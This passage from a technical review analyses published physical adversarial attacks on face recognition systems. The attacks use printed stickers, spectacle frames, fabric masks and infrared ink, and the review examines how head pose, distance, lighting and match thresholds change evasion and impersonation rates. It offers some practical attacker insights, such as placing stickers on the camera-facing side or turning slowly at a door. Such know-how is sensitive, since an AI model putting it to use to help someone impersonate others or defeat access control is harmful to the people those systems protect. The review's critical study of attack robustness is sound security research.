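0.94¹⁰ ≈ 0.54

times their value at the front. An attack that succeeds in 90% of frontal frames has odds of 9 to 1, which fall to about 4.8 to 1 at 10 degrees, or 83% of frames. The same factor would reduce a 50% success rate to 35%. A strong attack can therefore tolerate a turn that seriously weakens a marginal one.

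With the OpenFace networks, by contrast, each degree of pitch raised the attacker's odds of success by about 12%, so tilting the head 10 degrees up or down roughly tripled the odds compared with facing the camera. Each degree of roll cut the odds almost in half, which is surprising because alignment should remove roll. The photographs covered only about 4 degrees of roll, so this estimate may not hold beyond that range.

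The regression has limits even for the VGG networks. It combines frames from evasion and impersonation attempts, treats left and right turns alike, and assumes that each additional degree of rotation has the same effect. These simplifications are reasonable for symmetrical glasses and small head movements, but the formula can't be used to predict the effect of a 40-degree turn.

### Fifteen degrees, simulated and real

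The Face3DAdv experiments cover many more faces, most of them simulated. The researchers built 3D heads from photographs of 200 people and rendered each at yaws from −15 to 15 degrees, then at pitches over the same range. They also rendered a set that varied yaw, pitch and lighting together. In the main tests, the pattern covered the area around the eyes where glasses would sit.

This allows a comparison that the tests on real people lack. The researchers made some patterns with no simulated variation, some with random changes to a flat image (ordinary EOT), and some with the head turning in the simulation. They tested each pattern on the model they had used to make it. The table gives the share of rendered images in which that model matched the attacker to the chosen victim.

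| Model and test | No variation | Flat-image changes | Simulated head poses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, yaw | 89.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| ArcFace, pitch | 75.7% | 86.6% | 94.4% |
| ArcFace, mixed | 48.5% | 73.7% | 80.9% |
| CosFace, yaw | 83.8% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| CosFace, pitch | 61.3% | 75.7% | 85.2% |
| CosFace, mixed | 31.1% | 59.7% | 71.0% |

In the first column, a pattern made from a single view, with no allowance for movement, still worked in more than 80% of images across the range of yaws. This is evidence against the claim that a change of viewpoint defeats the pattern, at least for small turns. The figures are averages over the whole range, including frontal images, so success at the full 15 degrees may have been lower.

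Pitch weakened every kind of pattern in the table more than yaw did. Foreshortening doesn't explain the difference, since a 15-degree rotation shortens a flat pattern by about 3% whether the head turns or nods. The shape of the brow and nose under the spectacles may matter, or the models may be less robust to pitch than to yaw.

Simulating head poses added 7 to 11 percentage points for pitch and for the mixed set, where the flat-image changes had left room for improvement. It added almost nothing for yaw.

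Face3DAdv also samples poses with a high loss more often during the computation, which moves it from a plain average towards the worst-case rule. In a test with patterns made against CosFace, this raised success by at most 2.3 points over sampling all conditions equally often. In these experiments, including the right poses seems to have mattered more than their weighting.

The patterns were much less robust on models other than the one used to make them. A stronger version of Face3DAdv searches through the settings of a network that generates faces, much as AT3D searches through a face model. Patterns made this way against ArcFace and tested on CosFace succeeded in 42% of images across the yaws, 32% across the pitches and 20% in the mixed set. On ArcFace, the rates were 99.9%, 94% and 84%. A pattern used on a different model starts with less margin above the threshold, so a modest change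 of pose is more likely to push it below.

In the physical test, five volunteers wore printed spectacles and reproduced some of the poses. The attack on CosFace succeeded 69.4% of the time when yaw changed and 64.6% when pitch changed. With only five wearers, these rates must count individual images, not people. An older method that did not simulate head poses reached 53.5% and 42.4%, so the newer attack kept its advantage on real faces. The simulation can help compare methods, but it overestimated the attack's success by more than 20 points for both yaw and pitch, so its rates should not be read as predictions for real wearers.

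### Twenty-degree turns

*Robust Attacks on Deep Learning Face Recognition in the Physical World* tests the widest head turns in the group. Volunteers wore three FaceAdv stickers on parts of the face that the researchers had chosen separately for each model. The volunteers faced the camera, turned their heads 20 degrees to each side, and raised and lowered them by 20 degrees. For ArcFace, the stickers were mainly on one side of the face, so turning one way exposed them and turning the other way hid them.

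| Head position | ArcFace evasion | CosFace evasion | FaceNet evasion | ArcFace impersonation | CosFace impersonation | FaceNet impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facing the camera | 75% | 100% | 100% | 4.2% | 29.2% | 54.2% |
| Turned to expose the ArcFace stickers | 87.5% | 100% | 100% | 29.2% | 33.3% | 29.2% |
| Turned the other way | 75% | 100% | 87.5% | 0% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Raised | 76.3% | 100% | 100% | 12.5% | 41.7% | 16.7% |
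| Lowered | 87.5% | 100% | 100% | 8.3% | 25% | 45.8% |

The effect of turning the head on impersonation differed between models, and on each model success varied widely with the direction of the turn. Averaged over the four turned positions, success was 27% on FaceNet, half its frontal rate; 29% on CosFace, the same as from the front; and 12.5% on ArcFace, three times its frontal rate.

The position of the stickers convincingly explains the ArcFace results. Impersonation rose from 4% to 29% when the head turned the stickers toward the camera and fell to zero when it turned them away. An attacker who knows which side the camera will be on could therefore place the stickers on that side and succeed more often than from the front.

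The FaceNet result is harder to explain this way, because those stickers were on both eyebrows and the bridge of the nose. They should look much the same from either side, yet impersonation succeeded 29% of the time when the head turned one way and 17% when it turned the other. Raising the head also weakened the attack more than lowering it, perhaps because the brow tilts away from the camera. Komkov and Petiushko saw a similar pattern with their hat sticker. But on CosFace, where at least one sticker was also on the brow, the attack worked best with the head raised.

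Chance may account for some of these differences. The paper describes ten wearers, three victims and 20-second videos with about 110 frames each, and defines success as the share of frames. But nearly all the evasion rates are multiples of 1/8 and the impersonation rates are multiples of 1/24, a pattern one would not expect from thousands of frames. It suggests that the figures come from eight wearers and three victims, with each attempt counted as a success or a failure, though this is not stated in the paper.

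If it is right, the ArcFace stickers impersonated the victim in 1 of 24 attempts from the front and 7 of 24 with the head turned in the favourable direction. On FaceNet, successful attempts fell from 13 to 4 in the two worst positions. These changes are large enough to take seriously, although they all come from the same few people. The rise in ArcFace evasion from 75% to 87.5% would be due to a single wearer.

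The researchers also included photographs from different head poses when they computed the stickers. Sharif and colleagues likewise used the same head movements to make and test their frames, and the Face3DAdv simulation drew its poses from the range it later tested. So we can't tell from these results how quickly the patterns fail at angles their makers had not prepared for.

### What a turned head does without a pattern

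The evasion rates in the FaceAdv table may overstate the effect of the stickers. When the wearers turned so that the ArcFace stickers were, in the paper's words, "basically invisible to the camera", impersonation never succeeded, but evasion still succeeded 75% of the time, the same rate as from the front. The parts of the stickers that remained visible may have been enough to disturb the embedding, but ArcFace may also have failed to recognise some of the wearers simply because they had turned their heads.

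To separate these explanations, researchers need to photograph the same people at the same angles without the pattern. An example with invented numbers shows how much this comparison can change the result. Suppose Anna turns her head in front of a camera with and without her evasion pattern, and we measure the share of frames in which the system fails to recognise her.

| Yaw | Without the pattern | With the pattern | Difference |
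|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1% | 80% | 79 points |
| 20° | 5% | 70% | 65 points |
| 45° | 60% | 85% | 25 points |

The pattern contributes least at 45 degrees, although the middle column alone makes the attack seem most effective there. The system already misses Anna in most frames at that angle, even without the pattern. At a steeper angle, it might miss her every time, and then no pattern could raise the evasion rate further. In that case the average similarity would be more informative, since it can keep falling after every frame has dropped below the threshold.

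If Anna only wants to walk past the camera, she may not care what causes the 85%. The comparison matters for judging the claim that the pattern still works when the head turns, and for deciding whether to defend the system against patterns or improve its recognition of turned faces.

*ViewFool* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) showed that unusual camera angles can cause many errors without any added pattern. The researchers tested two image classifiers on 100 three-dimensional models of rigid objects. The classifiers labelled about 80% of ordinary views correctly. The researchers then searched for angles that would mislead them. At the worst angles their main method found by rotating the camera, one classifier mislabelled 92% of the objects and the other 85%. Even a random search over rotations produced errors in 52% and 46% of cases.

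These percentages don't apply to face recognition. The classifiers had to choose among 1,000 kinds of object, and the search allowed views from any side, whereas a camera at a door mostly captures upright heads from the front. Dong and colleagues were also looking for the worst angles. But their experiment does show that a wrong answer from a strange angle is poor evidence that a pattern caused it.

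A general figure for how well software recognises faces in profile wouldn't replace the missing comparison, because how often a system misses turned faces depends on its threshold, the people in the test and their enrolled photographs. A system with several enrolled views of a person should recognise them at angles where one with only a passport photograph fails. The miss rate for bare faces therefore has to come from the same system and the same wearers as the attack.

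The Face3DAdv simulations indirectly suggest that pose alone caused errors. The table shows how weak patterns made to fool CosFace, with no simulated variation, performed on ArcFace.

| Conditions | Evasion | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| Yaw only | 27.4% | 12.6% |
| Pitch only | 45.0% | 9.6% |
| Yaw, pitch and lighting together | 68.3% | 5.2% |

As conditions became harder, impersonation succeeded less often, while evasion succeeded more than twice as often. Weakened patterns alone would not explain this, because both rates should then have fallen. The most likely explanation is that the turned and unevenly lit faces already scored lower against the enrolled photographs, which would help evasion but not impersonation. This is again an inference, since the attack tables do not give scores for the same rendered faces without a pattern.

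Zheng and colleagues' study has the clearest control of the four. Without the sticker, each person's average similarity to their own photograph stayed between 0.88 and 0.95 as the camera moved, so the angle did not cause the large drop seen with the sticker on. Sharif and colleagues also report that the networks recognised the attackers correctly in ordinary images. Both studies cover small angles, where a control is less important. The FaceAdv pose results include only faces with stickers, although a control would be most useful there.

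In Zheng and colleagues' tests of facial expression, the sticker lowered one wearer's similarity to their own photograph by about the same amount whether the face was neutral or sad. The score fell by 0.45 with a neutral face (from 0.83 to 0.38) and by 0.48 with a sad one (from 0.66 to 0.18). Without the sticker-free videos for comparison, the sticker would have seemed far more effective on the sad face, because the sad expression alone lowered the score from 0.83 to 0.66.

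For worn patterns, the same object with an ordinary design is a better control than a bare face, because a spectacle frame or mask can hide more of an eye or cheek when the head turns, whatever its colours. Komkov and Petiushko used a plain hat in this way, and Zolfi and colleagues used ordinary masks. For FaceAdv, the equivalent would be to photograph the volunteers at all five head positions with blank stickers in the same places. Until someone does this, we can't tell how much of the 75% to 100% evasion rates at 20 degrees was due to the pattern.

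## How far attacks hold up across distance and lighting

When a wearer steps back from the camera, the face shrinks in the picture, but alignment enlarges it again to the network's input size. In the FaceAdv tests, this was 112 by 112 pixels for ArcFace, 96 by 112 for CosFace and 160 by 160 for FaceNet. A sticker that covers a fifth of the face's width therefore covers a fifth of the network's input, whether the wearer is half a metre or three metres away. Distance starts to matter when the camera records too little detail.

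### Where the pixels run out

The width of an object in a picture is roughly

width in pixels = focal length in pixels × real width / distance

The focal length in pixels measures how strongly the camera magnifies. The table uses a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a face 15 cm wide and a sticker 6 cm wide.

| Distance | Width of the face | Width of the sticker | Skin covered by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
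| 0.5 m | 300 pixels | 120 pixels | 0.5 mm |
| 1.34 m | 112 pixels | 45 pixels | 1.3 mm |
| 3 m | 50 pixels | 20 pixels | 3 mm |
| 5 m | 30 pixels | 12 pixels | 5 mm |

Up to 1.34 metres, this camera records at least as many pixels across the face as ArcFace takes as input, so the pattern loses almost no resolution when the person moves within that range. Beyond it, the software fills in pixels that the camera never recorded. At 5 metres, it enlarges the sticker from 12 pixels to about 45 without adding detail. For FaceNet, which takes a larger input, the limit is 94 centimetres. Doubling the lens's focal length doubles every distance in the table.

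Fine detail disappears first, as in the stop-sign experiments. At 5 metres, this camera would blur stripes 2.5 mm wide into grey, while blocks 2 cm wide would still span four pixels each. FaceAdv, PadvFace and the fabric mask all favour coarse patterns, because their makers added a penalty called total variation to the computation:

TV = Σ √((pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)²)

Here pᵢ,ⱼ is the value of the pixel in row i and column j. Sharp jumps between neighbouring pixels raise the penalty, which steers the computation toward gradual changes. FaceAdv includes the penalty because printers reproduce sharp jumps badly. It probably helps at a distance too, but none of the three papers measures that benefit separately.

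### From 30 to 70 centimetres

*Robust Attacks on Deep Learning Face Recognition in the Physical World* reports tests of the FaceAdv stickers at three distances, which the researchers associate with unlocking a phone, entering a building and paying by face. The wearers faced the camera under constant room light.

| Goal and model | 30 cm | 50 cm | 70 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion, ArcFace | 87.5% | 75% | 37.5% |
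| Evasion, CosFace | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Evasion, FaceNet | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Impersonation, ArcFace | 4.2% | 4.2% | 8.3% |
| Impersonation, CosFace | 29.2% | 29.2% | 29.2% |
| Impersonation, FaceNet | 45.8% | 54.2% | 33.3% |

The researchers call the stickers stable across these distances. They attribute this to computing the stickers from photographs taken at several distances and to resizing each face in their simulation as the real system would. That description fits the results for CosFace, but evasion of ArcFace fell by more than half.

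Lost resolution is an unlikely cause. With the example camera, a face at 70 centimetres is still 214 pixels wide, nearly twice the 112-pixel width of ArcFace's input. The researchers' webcam took 960-by-1,280-pixel pictures. A face at that distance would be narrower than 112 pixels only if the webcam's focal length were under about 520 pixels. Its field of view would then be about 100 degrees across the 1,280-pixel side, far wider than an ordinary webcam's.

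The light may have changed with the distance. The camera and the lamp stood on the same table, and light from a small lamp weakens with the square of the distance. If the lamp stayed in place while the wearers moved back, 130 lux at 50 centimetres would have dropped to about 66 lux at 70 centimetres. The same stickers also did worse against ArcFace in dim light.

Perspective could also have played a part. If the bridge of the nose is 10 centimetres in front of the ears, a camera 30 centimetres from the bridge magnifies it by a third more than the ears, but a camera 70 centimetres away magnifies it by only a seventh more. Resizing the picture can't remove this distortion, which might make a face harder to recognise at close range even without stickers. Photographs of bare faces at each distance would show whether it had this effect.

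The fall could also be partly chance. If the percentages come from eight wearers, as the head-pose results suggested, ArcFace missed seven of them at 30 centimetres, six at 50 and three at 70.

### A walk down a corridor

Zolfi and colleagues tested their fabric mask on fifteen men and fifteen women, who walked along a long corridor in view of a Dahua network camera. Each person walked it seven times, once with a bare face and once in each of six masks. The system ran the same ArcFace model that the team had used to design the mask's pattern, with a threshold of 0.38, which gave a false accept rate of 1%. To make the test harder for the attack, the team enrolled each person with both ordinary photographs and copies that had a standard mask added digitally.

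The table gives the share of frames in which the system recognised the wearer, counting only frames in which it had detected a face.

| What the person wore | Frames recognised |
|---|---|
| No mask | 74.8% |
| Mask with random colours | 54.8% |
| Ordinary blue mask | 53.0% |
| Mask showing the lower half of a man's face | 30.9% |
| Mask showing the lower half of a woman's face | 28.4% |
| Adversarial pattern on fabric | 5.7% |
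| Adversarial pattern on paper | 4.6% |

Covering half the face lowered the system's performance by about 22 percentage points, and the adversarial pattern lowered it by another 47. Random colours had no more effect than plain blue, so a busy design isn't enough to cause the extra drop.

The system named a person only after recognising them in seven out of ten consecutive frames, and it identified just one of the 30 people in the fabric mask. If the recognised frames had been scattered at random, at a rate of 5.7%, the chance of seven in any given ten would be about one in five million. They must have been concentrated in particular people or particular stretches of the walk, but the 5.7% average doesn't show which.

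This test is much closer to surveillance than one with the wearer sitting at a table, and the pattern clearly kept working as the distance changed. Its maximum range is still unknown because Zolfi and colleagues don't report the corridor's length or separate results for its near and far ends. The results also exclude frames in which the detector missed the face, so the far end may have contributed little. A mask has an advantage over a sticker at long range because it is larger. At 5 metres, a mask as wide as the face would be 30 pixels wide in the example camera's image, while the sticker would be 12.

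As with turned heads, a longer test would need bare-face results for comparison, here at every distance. The system failed to recognise even bare faces in a quarter of the corridor frames, and with the example camera a face 10 metres away is only 15 pixels wide.

### Brighter and dimmer rooms

Printed patterns, unlike projected ones, keep their contrast as a room gets brighter, and the camera usually adjusts its exposure to compensate. Moderate changes in brightness should therefore matter little. In a dim room, the camera has to amplify a weak signal, which adds noise, or keep the shutter open longer, which blurs a moving face. A face moving sideways at half a metre a second shifts by 17 mm during an exposure of a thirtieth of a second, more than a quarter of the width of a 6 cm sticker. In very bright light, pale areas can reach the camera's maximum value, and the differences between them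 disappear from the image.

The FaceAdv researchers tested three light levels at 50 centimetres, with the wearers facing the camera.

| Goal and model | 30 lux | 130 lux | 250 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion, ArcFace | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Evasion, CosFace | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Evasion, FaceNet | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Impersonation, ArcFace | 4.2% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Impersonation, CosFace | 29.2% | 29.2% | 33.3% |
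| Impersonation, FaceNet | 29.2% | 54.2% | 41.7% |

Dim light cut successful impersonation against FaceNet by nearly half and successful evasion of ArcFace by a third, so their conclusion that performance changes only slightly with brightness understates its effect. No impersonation against ArcFace succeeded at 250 lux, which they partly blame on their lighting model, but the drop from 4.2% to zero is probably a difference of one successful attempt.

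The range of lighting tested is narrower than the paper's labels suggest. The paper describes 130 lux as a sunny day, but offices are often lit to around 500 lux and direct sunlight reaches tens of thousands. The results cover dim to moderately lit rooms and do not extend to outdoor lighting.

Zheng and colleagues also used three light levels, which they called dark, normal and light, but they gave no lux values. The light came from a ring lamp 50 centimetres in front of the wearer, who kept a neutral expression. The team compared a version of the PadvFace sticker that allowed for changes in light and expression with one that allowed for neither, using three people for evasion and three pairs for impersonation. Each cell gives the lowest and highest average similarity across the three light levels.

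| Person or pair | No sticker | Sticker made without the changes | Sticker made with the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion, person 4 | 0.81 to 0.83 | 0.48 to 0.50 | 0.36 to 0.38 |
| Evasion, person 7 | 0.92 to 0.96 | 0.38 to 0.44 | 0.29 to 0.38 |
| Evasion, person 9 | 0.90 to 0.93 | 0.49 to 0.56 | 0.43 to 0.48 |
| Person 7 as person 8 | 0.20 to 0.22 | 0.36 to 0.37 | 0.37 to 0.40 |
| Person 8 as person 9 | 0.10 to 0.14 | 0.33 to 0.37 | 0.37 to 0.42 |
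| Person 9 as person 10 | 0.03 to 0.04 | 0.32 to 0.37 | 0.40 to 0.41 |

Changes in lighting shifted a sticker's average score by at most 0.09, far less than the sticker itself changed the score. That can still decide the outcome when the score is near the threshold. With a threshold of 0.35, person 7's better sticker would on average have evaded recognition in the dark and light conditions but failed in the normal one.

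The second version of the sticker scored better than the first at every light level, and Zheng and colleagues take its better scores as evidence that modelling light and expression makes a sticker more robust. But its scores varied about as much between light levels as the first version's did, so modelling light and expression seems to have made the sticker stronger overall without making it less sensitive to light. Because the team added both together, the improvement can't be credited to light alone.

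Both studies varied the strength of the light but not its direction. Unlike a ring lamp in front, a lamp to one side puts half the face in shadow and may leave a sticker only partly lit.

### Varying brightness during the computation

The usual way to prepare a pattern for different light is to multiply the whole picture by a random factor at each step of the optimisation. Singh, Momiyama and colleagues (2021), in *On Brightness Agnostic Adversarial Examples Against Face Recognition Systems*, argue that real changes are less uniform, because the printer, the printed surface, the room light and the camera each alter brightness in their own way. They therefore use three factors:

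new value = old value × a × b × c

The factor a multiplies every pixel value in the picture, b only those in the pattern, and c only those inside a randomly placed rectangle. If a = 1.1, b = 0.9 and c = 0.7, a pattern pixel with a value of 0.50 becomes 0.35 inside the rectangle and 0.50 outside it, while a skin pixel of the same value becomes 0.39 inside and 0.55 outside. The rectangle roughly imitates a shadow across part of the face and part of the pattern. As in EOT, each step of the computation accounts for several such variations.

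These uneven changes make the loss fluctuate, which makes a good pattern harder to find. Singh and colleagues therefore use a curriculum that begins with almost no variation, then widens the range of brightness and alters the pattern's own brightness more often as the attack improves.

They tested the method on image files, using four recognition models. For each type of attack, they made 100 adversarial images and applied 100 random brightness changes to each. They tested each pattern on the model used to make it. The table shows each attack's success rate, averaged over the four models.

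| Attack | No variation | One factor for the whole picture | Uneven changes | Uneven changes with curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses, evasion | 53% | 60% | 62% | 68% |
| Glasses, impersonation | 38% | 45% | 50% | 55% |
| Sticker, evasion | 46% | 57% | 67% | 73% |
| Sticker, impersonation | 50% | 62% | 67% | 73% |

Each addition helped on average, but the test favours the last two columns because it used the same kind of uneven changes that were used to compute the pattern. Testing with measured shadows or real lamps would have been fairer. The benefit also nearly vanished on models other than the one used to make the pattern. On those models, sticker impersonation succeeded about 14% of the time with the full method and 12% with no variation.

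For their physical test, Singh and colleagues printed the altered face images at nine brightness levels and photographed the prints from various angles. The full method again did best. But a print is flat and already contains the face's shadows, so the test can't show how light falls on a person wearing the pattern.

### Cameras that bring their own light

Some face recognition systems light the face with their own near-infrared lamps, so they can work in complete darkness. Near-infrared light lies just beyond the red end of the visible spectrum. In *The Invisible Threat*, George and Marcel (2025) describe near-infrared images as more robust to changes in lighting and note that software can compare them with visible-light photographs.

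A pattern for such a camera can't rely on colour, because the camera records a single grey channel and two inks that look different to a person may reflect infrared equally. Cohen and Sharif found in *Accessorize in the Dark* (2023) that their printer could produce only a little over half of the camera's range from black to white. They replaced the usual printability score with a simpler one that penalises any pixel darker or lighter than the printer could produce. Infrared images also vary less and contain fewer values than colour images, so it seemed plausible that they would be harder to attack.

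Cohen and Sharif tested printed spectacle frames on three people and six models. They took ten photographs for each combination of person, model and goal (evasion or impersonation). Evasion succeeded in 98% of the photographs and impersonation in 78%. Of the 18 impersonation attacks, 12 worked in all ten photographs and two worked in none. One of the models had extra training to resist patterns on the face. Against that model, impersonation success fell to 37%, but evasion still worked 97% of the time.

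These evasion rates aren't directly comparable with those from ArcFace with a threshold. The software returned the most similar person in its gallery, so evasion succeeded whenever anyone else ranked first, even with a low score. A threshold would make impersonation harder, because the chosen victim would have to score above the threshold as well as rank first.

The steady light that helps the camera also helps the attacker, who can design the pattern for one kind of illumination. But when a wearer moves twice as far from the lamps, their face receives about a quarter as much light, and the camera has to compensate. Cohen and Sharif did not test this. Their wearers faced the camera in one dark room and moved their heads slightly, with the blinds closed to keep out daylight, which also contains infrared.

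*Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* (2025) reports an average success rate of 82.46% in physical tests, compared with 64.18% for existing attacks.

### Conditions tested together

An adversarial pattern that works with a turned head, at a longer distance and in dim light separately can still fail when these conditions are combined. Suppose the match threshold is 0.35 and Anna's evasion pattern lowers her similarity to her own photograph to 0.20. If turning her head and dimming the room each raise the score by 0.10, either change alone leaves her unrecognised at 0.30, but both together raise it to 0.40 and the system recognises her. The effects may not simply add up, so the conditions need to be tested together.

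Distance and head pose also combine to make a sticker look narrower to the camera. A 6 cm sticker that is 12 pixels wide at 5 metres shrinks to about 8 pixels when the head turns 45 degrees, and to 6 at 60 degrees.

The FaceAdv researchers tested three distances, three light levels and five head positions, but varied only one factor at a time, so they covered nine of the 45 possible combinations. For example, they did not test a 20-degree head turn at 70 centimetres or at 30 lux. Zheng and colleagues combined light levels with camera movement, but the camera moved only a few degrees and always at 50 centimetres. They tested happy, sad and open-mouthed expressions only in normal light. The mixed set in the Face3DAdv simulations combined yaw, pitch and lighting, but not distance.

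In Zolfi and colleagues' corridor experiment, distance changed as people walked, and head position and light may have changed too. Nobody controlled or recorded these changes separately, so we can't tell which combination let the system recognise someone. None of these experiments measured how well a worn pattern works at a known distance of several metres with the head turned and light coming from one side, which are ordinary conditions for a surveillance camera.

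## Whether evasion and impersonation hold up equally well

*Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* states the usual view that evasion should be easier than impersonation, because the attacker can accept any wrong answer. The clearest evidence for this comes from the FaceAdv stickers in *Robust Attacks on Deep Learning Face Recognition in the Physical World*. Ten volunteers attempted both goals on three systems, first with stickers added to image files and then with printed stickers on their faces. They looked straight at the camera in both tests.

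| Goal and test | ArcFace | CosFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion, image files | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Evasion, real faces | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Impersonation, image files | 63% | 89% | 95% |
| Impersonation, real faces | 4% | 29% | 54% |

When the attacks moved from digital images to real faces, the average success rate fell by 3 percentage points for evasion and 53 for impersonation. The older spectacle-frame attack that the researchers tested for comparison never succeeded in impersonating the chosen victim on real faces, but it still evaded recognition 50% to 63% of the time.

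Part of this gap arises because the systems had no match threshold and always returned one name from a set of 153 people (the ten volunteers and 143 people from a public database). Evasion succeeded if the system returned any of the other 152 names, while impersonation required the name of one particular victim. Stickers that made the system return a name at random would evade recognition 99% of the time and impersonate the victim less than 1% of the time. Every successful impersonation also counted as an evasion, so the same stickers could never score lower on evasion than on impersonation.

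### Leaving one region and entering another

A system with a threshold lacks that built-in link, but evasion can still succeed in more ways than impersonation. Each enrolled embedding has a region around it on the sphere where any new embedding would match, and an attacker can leave their own region more easily than they can enter someone else's.

Chance offers almost no help with entering a chosen region. Take two random directions in 512 dimensions and turn the axes until the first direction lies along one of them. The cosine between the two is then a single coordinate of the second direction. The squares of its 512 coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/512 and the typical size of a coordinate is

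√(1/512) ≈ 0.044

A similarity of 0.3 is nearly seven times the typical spread, so a random direction would reach it about twice in a trillion tries.

Two in a trillion should not be read as a false accept rate, because real faces are more alike than that figure implies. Zheng and colleagues measured ten pairs of different people without stickers and found similarities from −0.08 to 0.20. The average was 0.09 and the standard deviation about 0.08, so a similarity of 0.3 is less than three standard deviations above the average. Ten pairs photographed with the same equipment aren't enough to establish the true rate.

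The geometry may also explain why impersonation suffers more when the view changes. Suppose a head turn or a printing error pushes the embedding by an amount d in a direction unrelated to either person. Rescaling the embedding to its standard length then divides its similarity to each person by √(1 + d²). With d = 0.6, an impersonator's similarity to the victim falls from 0.40 to 0.34, below a threshold of 0.35. An evader's similarity to their own photograph falls from 0.30 to 0.26, which makes the evasion safer. But if a turn hides the pattern, the embedding moves back towards the wearer's own, and both attacks weaken.

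An altered image can match the victim and still match the attacker. If two people's embeddings are at right angles, a point halfway between them has a similarity of 0.71 to each, so it matches both at any lower threshold. *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) found that this happens often. The researchers altered image files slightly so that a model called MobileFace would match the attacker to a victim, then tested the files on other models. The files matched the victim in 25.6% of cases on average, but they avoided a match with the attacker in only 2.2% of cases on one model and 18.2% on another. When the researchers optimised for both goals with their own method, those evasion rates rose to 5.4% and 32.5%.

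Evasion was rarer than impersonation here, but the original files were not designed for evasion. The changes were also faint and left the attacker's features almost intact, whereas a sticker or mask covers some of those features.

### One frame or every frame

An impersonator at a gate may need only one accepted frame, while someone avoiding surveillance has to succeed in every frame that counts. If each frame succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then over n frames

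chance of at least one impersonation = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

chance of evading in every frame = pⁿ

An impersonator who succeeds in 4% of frames has a 98% chance of at least one match in 100 frames, while an evader who succeeds in 95% of frames has a 0.6% chance of going unrecognized in all 100. On this calculation, the impersonator is more likely to achieve their purpose despite a far lower success rate per frame.

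But real frames are far from independent. A camera that records 30 frames a second takes 100 in just over three seconds. During that time the wearer, the pattern and the enrolled photograph stay the same, and the head may hardly move, so an attack that fails in one frame will probably fail in the next. The table treats the 100 frames as a smaller number of independent looks and assumes that all the frames within a look give the same result.

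| Independent looks in 100 frames | At least one match, at 4% | Evasion throughout, at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 34% | 60% |
| 1 | 4% | 95% |

The bottom row may be the closest to FaceAdv's result on ArcFace. If the 4% there is one success in 24 attempts, as the percentages suggest, a longer video might not have made the other 23 succeed. The paper doesn't give the frame-by-frame results needed to check this.

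Movement gives the camera more independent views of a face, which helps an impersonator but hurts an evader. An impersonator at a door can turn slowly until an angle works. Against ArcFace, one 20-degree turn raised FaceAdv's impersonation rate from 4% to 29%. An evader crossing a station could be recognised at each new angle.

Few researchers have tested whether evasion works in every frame. In *Invisible Mask* (2018), a volunteer wore a cap fitted with infrared lamps and turned his head as far as he could for five seconds. The software found no face in any frame, but this was only one clip, and the lamps hid the face from the detector instead of changing the face's embedding.

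Limits on attempts restrict the impersonator. If a door system locks after five failed tries and checks one frame per try, an impersonator with a 4% success rate per try has an 18% chance of getting in, assuming the frames are independent. The limit offers less protection if the system searches a whole video during each try. A surveillance camera has no such limit and can keep checking frames for as long as the person is in view.

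Rules that require several matching frames also make impersonation harder, but they make evasion easier. Zolfi and colleagues' corridor system named a person only after seven matches in ten frames. Suppose an impersonator matches the victim in half of all frames, independently. The chance of success in any ten frames is then 17%, compared with 99.9% if one match were enough. The chance of being named falls by the same amount for an evader whom the system recognises in half of all frames. The rule makes less difference when neighbouring frames tend to give the same result.

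### Tests of both goals under varied views

In most physical studies that report both evasion and impersonation, evasion was easier. In the tests described earlier, this was true of Sharif and colleagues' later spectacle frames, Cohen and Sharif's infrared version, and the FaceAdv stickers in all five head positions.

Some of this advantage does not come from the pattern's design. *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* tests infrared-absorbing ink applied to the face in shapes and positions optimised on a frontal photograph, with randomly placed ink as a control. The researchers recorded about 350 frames as the wearer looked ahead, looked up and turned within a 30-degree range. The table gives the share of frames in which each attack succeeded, which appears to mean that the system failed to identify the wearer.

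| Attack | ResNeSt | LightCNN | LightCNN-DVG | LightCNN-Rob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised ink | 95% | 83% | 80% | 71% |
| Spectacle frames, Cohen and Sharif's method | 100% | 55% | 23% | 79% |
| Randomly placed ink | 91% | 29% | 14% | 50% |

Random ink did almost as well as optimised ink on ResNeSt but far worse on the next two models, so the optimisation clearly mattered there. Impersonation rates need less correction for the effect of random ink, because it will hardly ever make a model identify the wearer as one chosen person. The paper gives no comparable impersonation rate for real faces. For its physical impersonation test, it reports only how far the probability of the wearer's true identity fell, which doesn't show whether the model ranked the victim first.

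Impersonation isn't always much harder than evasion. *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* (2023) describes edits to a whole face image that succeeded in ten out of ten digital trials for each goal. On real faces, Yang and colleagues tested their printed three-dimensional pieces for impersonation only. They succeeded with 23 of 50 pairs on one device and with 3 to 7 of 10 pairs on three others. The pieces copied some of the victim's features and covered more of the face than FaceAdv's stickers did. FaceAdv's 4% success rate on ArcFace is therefore not a general limit on physical impersonation.

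### The threshold and the victim

Evasion succeeded far more often than impersonation at 0.35 and 0.72, the two thresholds applied earlier to Zheng and colleagues' individual averages. The table extends the count for those ten people to other thresholds.

| Threshold | Evade recognition | Pass for the victim |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | 9 |
| 0.30 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.40 | 9 | 2 |
| 0.50 | 9 | 0 |

With the same stickers and photographs, impersonation is easier than evasion at a similarity threshold of 0.20, equally easy at 0.30, and harder from 0.40 upwards. The 0.20 threshold is unrealistically lenient, since one of the nine pairs already reached it without a sticker. Even so, a general claim that impersonation is harder holds only if the threshold is reasonably strict.

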